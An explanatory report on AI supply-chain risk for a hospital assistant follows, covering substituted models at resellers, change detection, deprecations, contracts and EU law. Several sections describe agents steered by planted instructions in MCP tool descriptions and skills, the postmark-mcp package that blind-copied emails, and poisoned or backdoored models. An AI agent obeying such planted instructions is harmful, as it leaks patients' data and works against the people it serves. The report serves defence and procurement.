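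The largest loss of quality was in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answered 83.82% of questions correctly on a medical licensing test through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The identity check still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a buyer who had tested only the model's identity would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. Most of these resellers were run by individuals who did not identify themselves, so they are a poor guide to companies with which a hospital would sign a contract.

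Newer tests can cheaply check whether a reseller is serving the model it claims to. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a short list, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. *KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and detected all 155 substitutions tried without wrongly rejecting any of 16 honest controls. But Miao and colleagues found that changed settings could make an honest service fail their test, and that the test couldn't distinguish a swapped model from an added search tool. Neither method can check the official provider, because its service is the reference.

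### Comparing a service with its own past

A customer without a reference copy of the model can record a service's answers at approval and compare later answers with them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with very few requests. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same word every time. But for a few prompts, two words are so close to equally likely that the model sometimes starts with one and sometimes with the other, and even a tiny change in the weights can make it consistently pick one.

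The program tries short random prompts until it has five that produce such ties, then records 50 answers to each. For every later check, it sends each prompt three times. If two words are equally likely, a prompt gives three identical answers by chance a quarter of the time, but all five prompts do so in only about one in a thousand checks (0.25⁵). Fifteen requests are therefore enough to notice when the ties have disappeared.

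Researchers checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another on 29 January. Two more might be related to a similar swap of a DeepSeek model. Even hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents per service per year.

The method can't distinguish between improvements, faults and new server software. It also can't show that the provider was running the advertised model in the first place. An unexplained alarm can still be useful. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one Claude model.

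| Method | Reference | Requests per check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Published weights | 200–250 per test | Substitution of only some requests |
| *API-TAIL* | Published weights | 200 | Some closely related substitutes |
| Miao and colleagues | Official service | 250 | Changes by the official provider |
| Chauvin and colleagues | The same service earlier | 15, after set-up | A false claim that was there from the start |

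Secure hardware could provide more direct evidence of which model is running. Cai and colleagues suggest that providers run models in the protected environments described in the previous section and give customers attestation reports that identify the model. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced words produced per second by less than 3%. A provider could also report that a secret model's hash is unchanged without revealing the weights. But a provider that owns vulnerable servers might be able to forge the report.

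### When the provider retires the approved version

Providers also change models openly. Many let customers request a fixed version, often with a date in its name, which prevents routine updates from changing the answers. But customers can use that version only while the provider offers it.

Cloudflare's *Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (8 May 2026) set 30 May as the last day for Kimi K2.5, the model on which Cursor had built Composer 2. From then on, Cloudflare would automatically send requests for K2.5 to K2.6, at a higher price. If a customer missed the notice, its program would have kept working, but with a model that nobody at the customer's company had tested.

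Together AI also redirects some requests. Its policy distinguishes upgrades from new models, and it considers silently redirecting requests to a new model "misleading". A release counts as new if, for example, its behaviour changes greatly or its price changes by more than 10%. Customers then have two weeks to switch. Yet when Together AI replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 14-billion-parameter one, it called this an upgrade because the two had the "same lineage". Chauvin and colleagues call the second model "entirely different". *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes substituting another model from changing a model that the provider still considers the same. A hospital needs to know about both, because either could affect the doses in its letters.

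OpenAI announces a shutdown date after which an old model stops accepting requests. On 2 June 2026, it told customers it would shut down a small image model on 1 December. *Clarification needed*, a thread on its user forum, quotes 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5-2025-08-07, a fixed version from August 2025. A customer who chose that version on its first day would have 16 months before needing to approve a replacement.

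A shutdown may be safer for the hospital than a redirect, even though it is more disruptive. If the speech service stopped, doctors would notice within minutes and could type their notes. They might take weeks to notice that a new model wrote some doses differently.

The hospital might never receive the notice either. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, OpenAI told developers in July 2026 that it would remove older audio and transcription models on 20 January 2027. If the speech company used one of them, OpenAI would email the speech company, and the hospital would rely on that company to pass the notice on. A contract can require the speech company to do so, but it can't keep a model running after its owner shuts it down.

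### How a tool's description influences an agent

Many agents connect to their tools, such as programs for searching records or sending email, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and replies. A program called an MCP server provides the tools and a plain-language description of each. The agent's software adds these descriptions to the text the model reads, along with the user's request and the owner's instructions.

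The model cannot reliably distinguish a tool's description from an instruction, so whoever writes the description has some influence over the agent. Suppose the hospital gives its assistant a calendar tool for follow-up appointments. If the tool's description included an instruction to put each patient's diagnosis in the appointment title, the agent might copy the diagnosis from the hospital's records, even though the calendar company has no access to them.

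**Skills** give a supplier even more ways to influence an agent. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill as a small package of written instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. An attacker can put harmful orders in the instructions, hide harmful code in a script, or write the skill's summary so that the agent is more likely to choose it.

### The postmark-mcp package

An attack on email users in September 2025 worked through a tool's own code, without misleading the agent. The attacker published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, using the name of the email delivery company Postmark. According to Postmark, which had no connection with the package, the attacker built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then blind-copied every outgoing email to an address the attacker chose, which the other recipients could not see.

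The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reports that the change took one line of code and that users were downloading the package about 1,500 times a week. Koi Security discovered it. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If both dates are right, the attacker published all 15 harmless versions within about two days. That is little time to reach 1,500 weekly downloads, so the first date may be wrong.

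A careful review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong with the code. Staying on that version would have protected users, but waiting three days before each update might not have been enough, because the public entry in OSV's vulnerability database, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), appeared nine days after the malicious release. Checking the publisher would have worked from the start, because Postmark had never published its own server on npm.

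### What scans of public registries have found

*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports automated scans of every skill available on ClawHub, a public registry, and the 100 most used skills on another site, skills.sh. The researchers checked flagged skills from an older copy of ClawHub by hand and confirmed that 76 were malicious, including some that installed malware or stole data. The count includes copies that attackers had republished under other names, so there were probably fewer distinct attacks. But the team did not have time to check every flagged skill, and attackers kept uploading more. The findings show that malicious skills reached a public registry, but the count can't be used to estimate how common they are.

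*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) classifies 632 instances of 13 harmful patterns in confirmed malicious skills. One skill can contain several patterns, so 632 is not the number of malicious skills.

Scanning a registry also reveals little about tools that run on a supplier's machines. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of MCP servers on the public internet, warns that running servers may differ substantially from their registry entries. The hospital could pin the version of a package it ran itself, but a supplier can change the code on a remote server without publishing a new version. The hospital's software could store a hash of the approved tool descriptions and stop the agent if any changed. That would detect a rewritten description, but not a change to the server's code that secretly copied every email.

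### Repeated tests and narrow permissions

The hospital has to repeat its approval tests on anything that can change without a new file. It could keep 300 recordings of invented dictations with known doses, send them to the speech service every week, and compare the transcripts. If a new model dropped the dose from 1% of notes, the chance of seeing at least one error would be about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If it dropped one dose in a thousand, the chance would be 26%, and the tests would almost certainly miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

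The hospital should regularly replace some recordings and send them among ordinary requests, so that the supplier can't easily recognise them. It also has to decide how large a difference should raise an alarm. A daily statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt the service about 18 times a year when nothing had changed. A 1% rate would reduce this to about four times a year but miss more real changes.

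Because tests will miss some changes, the hospital should also limit what a changed component can do. The speech service needs audio but no access to patient records. A calendar tool needs only a time and an appointment number, so the hospital's own software can remove everything else before the request leaves. The hospital's mail system could reject any recipient, including anyone blind-copied, whose address is not in the patient's record.

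The mail system has to enforce that rule, because a malicious tool could ignore it. Letting the tool's machine contact only the mail service, as the hospital might do for its gateway, would probably not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the blind copy went through the same service as the original email. Even under strict permissions, a tool still gets the data it needs for its job. An email tool on a supplier's server has to receive the letter to send it, and the supplier could keep a copy without adding a recipient.

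## What buyers are required to check and what they can find out

The hospital can test what its suppliers deliver, but it can learn how they made it only if the suppliers disclose that information. Some laws now require them to do so. If the hospital is in the European Union (EU), two laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products that contain software or electronics. Both place most duties on the companies that make or sell a product, and many of those duties have not taken effect yet.

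### When a buyer becomes the provider

The AI Act distinguishes a system's "provider", roughly the organisation that develops it and releases it or puts it to use under its own name, from its "deployer", which uses it. Providers of high-risk systems have the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list in the Act, which includes sorting emergency patients by urgency. It can also be high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside assessment, such as a medical device, or if it helps to keep such a product safe.

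A buyer can become a provider without intending to. The European Commission's *Article 25* page, which carries the text as amended in July 2026, lists three ways:

- The buyer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can still divide the duties differently.
- The buyer substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
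- The buyer changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The last is the easiest to do by accident. If the hospital bought a general chatbot and staff began using it to decide which emergency patients to see first, the hospital could become the provider of a high-risk system even though nobody had changed any code.

The hospital put the letter assistant together itself from a model, a library and several services, so the hospital would probably count as the provider from the start. But the assistant may not be high-risk. Drafting letters is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a tool that only turns a doctor's notes into prose may not be a medical device. The assistant could become high-risk if it began to suggest doses.

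The July amendments, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also affect tools built into a regulated product. Software used only for non-safety purposes, such as user assistance or convenience, no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A wrong dose in a letter could endanger a patient's health, so a manufacturer who built the assistant into a medical device couldn't avoid the high-risk rules just by calling it an aid.

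The hospital should determine early whether the assistant is high-risk, because several of its rights to information depend on the answer. If the assistant is not high-risk, the duties in Article 25 don't apply to the hospital's suppliers.

### What suppliers have to hand over

When a buyer becomes the provider of a system that someone else first sold, the original provider must cooperate with the buyer. Since the July amendments, this expressly includes giving the buyer adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and granting access for testing where relevant. Buyers need these things most and can't get them from the system's interface.

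The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in its standard terms might be enough. The exception is defensible, since a company that sells a writing aid can't prepare documents for every medical use a customer might invent. But the sentence is so easy to add that many providers will probably include it, and their customers will then have no legal right to help.

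Under a separate rule, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), the think tank CERRE warns that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act.

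The rule exempts people who publish tools and components under a free and open-source licence, but not those who publish general-purpose AI models. If the letter assistant were high-risk, the rule would require nothing of the volunteers behind the gateway library, but the developer of the open-weight model would need a written agreement with the hospital. It is hard to see how that would work, because the two have never been in contact and the developer may not know the hospital exists. A developer with 100,000 downloads could publish one standard agreement for everyone, but it would contain only what the developer was willing to offer.

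The July amendments also made breaches of these two duties punishable by fines. The duty to make a written agreement applies to both parties, so a large supplier that refuses to sign could be fined, but so could a small buyer that goes ahead without a signature. This gives the hospital a new argument in negotiations, but it could also leave the hospital in breach because the supplier refused to sign.

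In practice, trade secrets limit what buyers can find out. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets when it covers the original provider's duty to cooperate, but does not mention them when it covers written agreements. A non-binding summary by the European Commission describes the protection as applying throughout. Suppliers will presumably write confidentiality into their agreements anyway. The Commission's AI Office may publish free, voluntary model terms for these agreements, which would help a hospital without a specialist lawyer more than they would help a large company.

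### What the developer of a general-purpose model has to disclose

Developers of general-purpose models have duties of their own, whether or not anybody uses the model in a high-risk system. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must:

- keep technical documentation about training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that plan to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
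- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model and they publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most powerful ones. A model whose licence adds commercial conditions, such as Kimi K2.5, may not qualify either.

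For the hospital, this exemption conflicts with the rule on written agreements. As the developer of a system, the hospital would normally be entitled to documentation about the model inside it, but the model's developer need not prepare any because the model is open. If the assistant were high-risk, the model's developer would have to agree in writing to provide information that another article of the same law excuses it from compiling. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25, and they could usefully address this conflict.

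The summary of training content is the only one of these documents that every buyer can read. The hospital could learn from it that the developer used a web crawl from a certain period, but not whether the crawl contained poisoned pages.

These duties started on 2 August 2025, with special rules for older models, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. A developer generally can't avoid them by selling only a finished product with the model inside, because the Commission treats that as placing the model on the market. Purely internal uses can be exempt under certain conditions.

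### A delay of at least a year

Article 25 and the technical requirements for high-risk systems have not taken effect. Systems on the Act's list were due to comply by 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the amendments took effect on 27 July. Systems on the list now have until 2 December 2027, and those that are high-risk because of product law have until 2 August 2028.

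The EU said it delayed the rules because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late and several countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise compliance. If the rules had started on time, companies might have paid for compliance work without knowing what would satisfy an inspector. But during the delay, a buyer who needs documents from a supplier has to negotiate for them.

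High-risk systems already in use on the new starting date have even longer, because they have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that. If such a system is meant for public authorities, its providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A public hospital may fall under this rule, depending on its legal status. The supplier of a tool the hospital bought in 2026 might then have no duty to answer detailed questions about it for almost four years.

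The duties could also shrink for medical devices. Where product law already gives equal or better protection, the amendments let the Commission limit many of the Act's requirements, including those in Article 25. The Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Until then, a device manufacturer can't be sure which of its suppliers will have to sign agreements or what they will have to agree to.

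### Protection against poisoning and flawed software

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change how they behave by exploiting their weaknesses. *AI contracts*, a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the threats that providers must address where appropriate. The measures must suit the risks and circumstances.

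That standard is realistic, because nobody can prove that a large model has no backdoor, but a provider could meet it and still deliver a poisoned model. The Act's wording fits an outsider who plants bad pages in a web crawl better than a developer who puts a backdoor in its own model. It is debatable whether such a developer counts as an unauthorised third party, although the provider that bought the model would have good reason to argue that it does.

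The Cyber Resilience Act is more concrete about checking suppliers. Manufacturers must "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties" so that the components don't compromise the product's security, according to *CHAPTER II*, a copy of part of the Act from the law firm Hannes Snellman. This includes open-source components that nobody sells, so a company that built LiteLLM into a product for hospitals would have to check it.

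Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, according to Heuking's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The reporting duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that manufacturers must keep reporting after they stop supporting a product, although their duty to fix flaws ends with the support period. A manufacturer could therefore have to report a flaw in a hospital's old equipment to the authorities without having to fix it.

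The duty begins when a manufacturer becomes aware of a problem, and it doesn't have to search its old products for one. A customer's complaint or a press report is enough to make it aware, so even a small buyer has some influence. If the hospital reads that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its dictation software, it can send the manufacturer a dated email with the evidence, which would make it difficult for the manufacturer to claim that it didn't know.

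Under the July amendments, a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cyber security requirements, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it is less reassuring about poisoning, because a manufacturer can check software packages and updates thoroughly without examining how the model was trained.

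Neither law covers every part of the hospital's supply chain. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products, so it may not cover a speech service that runs entirely on its supplier's machines. The hospital is not a manufacturer while only it uses the assistant, but it might become one if it sold the assistant to other hospitals.

### Which advice is binding

Government agencies and industry groups have published much more specific advice than the laws contain, but buyers and suppliers don't have to follow it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) gives a key question for each main risk, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" It also tells organisations to ask about AI features that suppliers add to systems they already have. This is useful advice for a hospital, for example, because a routine update might add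 a language model to its records software without anyone having approved a purchase.

The Australian agency acknowledges that using trusted sources lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that the effectiveness of new security tools "can be hard to verify". It also cites research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but doesn't explain how the organisations knew. Because poisoning is so hard to detect, the figure is not a sound basis for deciding how much to spend on checks.

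The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project, addresses suppliers more than buyers. Its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) lists separate controls for organisations that make models and organisations that build them into applications, and has separate advice for executives, security staff and AI engineers. The hospital is both kinds of organisation because it fine-tunes a model and runs it.

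The coalition wants developers to keep a manifest of their training data that lists exact versions, origins, hashes, the amount of text and every processing step. It also wants them to protect the record of how they mixed the sources. In its example, a developer takes 80% of the training text from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone could influence the model by changing those shares without altering any document, so every document's hash would still match.

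The British government's code of practice for AI cyber security and ETSI's EN 304 223 are both voluntary. A buyer can make either one binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

| Text | Who has to act | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 25 | Providers of high-risk systems; under Article 25, also their suppliers | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
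| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers | Applies since 11 September 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, due diligence | Manufacturers | Applies from 11 December 2027 |
| EN 304 223 and the British code | Organisations that adopt them | Voluntary |
| Australian and Coalition for Secure AI guidance | Organisations that adopt it | Voluntary |

### Questions for the hospital's six suppliers

The next table applies all this to the letter assistant, on the assumption that it is not high-risk.

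| Component | Question to ask | Evidence the supplier can give | Who must supply it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | What did you train it on, and did you start from another model? | Summary of training content, signed training record, test results | The developer must publish the summary; the rest is voluntary | Poisoned pages, or a backdoor with an unknown trigger |
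| Downloaded copy | Is this exactly the file the developer released? | Hash, developer's signature, scan results | Nobody, unless the developer or hub has promised it | Anything done before the developer signed |
| Annotated letters | Who annotated each letter, and did a model help? | Signed root hash for each batch, list of annotators, model version and instructions | The contractor, if the contract requires it | Wrong labels that look right |
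| Gateway library | Which packages does it need, and how do you announce flaws? | Lock file with hashes, build record, security notices | Nobody, if volunteers maintain it | Whether an intruder controls a maintainer's account |
| Rented accelerators | Which firmware is installed, and who can enter the building? | Attestation report, dates of fixes, list of processor certificates | The cloud company, if the contract requires it | Hidden functions in the chip, or a device on the memory bus |
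| Speech service | Which model are you running, and will you warn us before you change it? | Model version, notices of changes, names of its own suppliers | The speech company, if the contract requires it | What it does with the recordings, or small changes that tests miss |

The law guarantees the hospital only one item of evidence in this table, the summary of training content. Three of the six suppliers will provide more only if the contract requires it. For the other three, the hospital has to rely on what they choose to publish.

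If the assistant were high-risk and Article 25 applied, the fourth column would change because the contractor, the cloud company, the speech company and the model's developer would each need a written agreement with the hospital about the information the hospital required. The last column would stay the same because a duty to disclose covers only what the supplier knows. A developer that had overlooked a few hundred poisoned pages would have none to report.

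As with a bill of materials, the hospital should give the most weight to answers it can check. It can't test a statement such as "We take security seriously", so that statement is worthless as evidence. An answer such as "we don't know which crawl the base model used" is more useful, because the hospital then knows where to add its own controls.

Buyers can do some checks without help from suppliers. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which functions a model's software normally calls during development and testing, and investigating any different calls later. If the assistant never contacted an outside address during a month of trials but later tried to, the hospital would have good reason to stop it. A model that only wrote a wrong dose would make no unusual calls, so this method works better against malware than against backdoors.

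### Contract terms, and why small buyers seldom get them

The Australian Signals Directorate advises buyers to put security requirements in their contracts. Its suggestions include audit rights, continuity of service, a ban on using the buyer's data for training, and a clear division of responsibilities.

**Audit rights** let a customer, or an expert it appoints, inspect a supplier's records and systems. The hospital could use this right to see how its annotation contractor stores letters and who can edit them. It would learn less from auditing the speech company, which may have built its service on another developer's model, because the right to audit a company does not extend to that company's suppliers.

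**Notice of incidents** has to cover more than break-ins at the supplier itself. After the LiteLLM attack in March, a contractor might not have learned until August that attackers had stolen its cloud password. A promise to report a theft within two days of discovery would have been of little use during those five months. A better clause would also require the contractor to check its systems whenever a serious attack on one of its components becomes public, and to tell the hospital the result. For the speech service, the clause should cover planned model changes and any notices the speech company receives from its suppliers.

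**Exit terms** set out what happens when the hospital leaves or the supplier withdraws a service. The hospital needs its data back in a usable format and enough time to test a replacement. Together AI's two weeks' notice and Cloudflare's 22 days are too short for a hospital committee that meets once a month to approve clinical software. A supplier can promise to delete old recordings, but the hospital can hardly confirm that it has deleted every copy.

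Large suppliers usually offer small customers standard terms, partly because small customers have little bargaining power. Losing one hospital barely affects a cloud company's revenue. But some refusals to grant audit rights are reasonable. If a speech company had 2,000 customers and each could audit it for two days a year, it would face 4,000 days of audits, or 16 audits at once on every working day. The auditors would also see the systems that hold other hospitals' recordings, which is a security risk.

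A shared audit avoids most of this. One independent firm inspects the speech company, and every customer gets the report. The report's value depends on what the auditor examined. An audit of passwords and door locks may not cover the model, so the hospital should ask for the scope of the audit before it accepts the report. Several hospitals buying together would have more power to choose the scope and could share the cost of a lawyer.

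The hospital has no contract to negotiate with its other suppliers. It cannot require a volunteer maintainer to respond to problems at night, and it has no payment to withhold for a free download. It could pay a company to support the gateway library or supply a tested copy of the model. That company would be bound by a contract, but it would also add another supplier to the hospital's chain.

Even good contract terms help mostly after the damage is done. If a contractor returns letters with altered doses, a liability clause may cover the cost of correcting them, but it won't help the hospital detect the alteration. If the hospital has to choose, it should probably accept a lower compensation limit in exchange for prompt notice of changes and records it can check.

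### Refusing a supplier altogether

When important facts about a supplier can't be checked, a buyer or government can exclude that supplier. This saves the cost of checking, but it can also rule out a good product on weak grounds. Governments have excluded AI suppliers over evidence of a flaw, their country of origin, and their terms of use, and each reason requires different evidence.

The European Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (January 2026) proposes reducing dependence on "high-risk suppliers" in critical supply chains for information and communication technology. These are suppliers established in a country that poses cyber security concerns, or controlled by that country, an organisation established there or one of its nationals. The EU would identify the countries centrally, because national governments now take different approaches. Before setting restrictions, the Commission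 would have to gather evidence about which assets are critical and assess the economic effects. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopt it.

Under this definition, a supplier can be high-risk even if nobody has found a fault in its product. The argument for such a rule is that testing a product today cannot show whether a government might later order a company on its territory to hand over data or send out a harmful update. One objection is that the rule treats a careful company in a listed country as more dangerous than a careless one elsewhere. It may also push buyers towards fewer suppliers, so that a fault at one affects more organisations.

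Restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek show how this reason can be confused with evidence of a flaw. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, published an evaluation finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Australia can't have based its ban on this evaluation, which came seven months later.

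The evaluation is evidence of a weakness, not of a backdoor. It comes from a government that wants American developers to succeed, but researchers elsewhere can repeat the tests because DeepSeek publishes its weights. If a later version passed them, that would remove this objection but not the one to DeepSeek's home country.

The scope of a ban should also depend on the reason for it. DeepSeek's own app sends users' text to the company, which may have to obey Chinese authorities. Running the downloaded weights on a server with no internet connection largely removes that concern, but the model could still have a backdoor or be easy to manipulate. Banning the app alone would be enough to address the concern about data. Addressing the risks in the model itself would require a ban on downloaded copies and every model built from them. Buyers may not know which models those are, because suppliers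 can leave the base model out of an announcement, as happened with Composer 2.

The third reason led to a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, an American company. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use what it buys for any lawful purpose, and that a contractor should not be able to restrict military decisions. Anthropic replied that the designation exists to protect against sabotage by adversaries, not to punish a company over contract terms, and it challenged the decision in court.

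An army that builds a system around one company's model depends on that company, and a disagreement over permitted uses could interrupt the service at a bad moment. That risk is real whatever one thinks of the terms. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, whereas a poisoned dataset or a backdoor is dangerous because the buyer doesn't know about it. A customer that objects to published terms can buy from someone else. Calling the supplier a security risk can also discourage other companies from using its products, and it gives them no information about whether those products contain a fault.

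The hospital can separate these reasons in its purchasing policy. If it rejects a model because of a failed test, it should record the test and the version so that it can assess the next version afresh. If it rejects all models from a certain country, it has to ask every supplier, including the speech company, which base model it uses and require notice if that changes. If it objects to a supplier's terms, it needs legal advice more than a security scan.

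Excluding a supplier also takes time, since the hospital would have to fine-tune and retest a replacement. The hospital would know no more about the new model's training data than about the old one's. Unless the hospital has found an urgent danger, keeping the old model under tighter restrictions may be safer until the replacement passes its tests.
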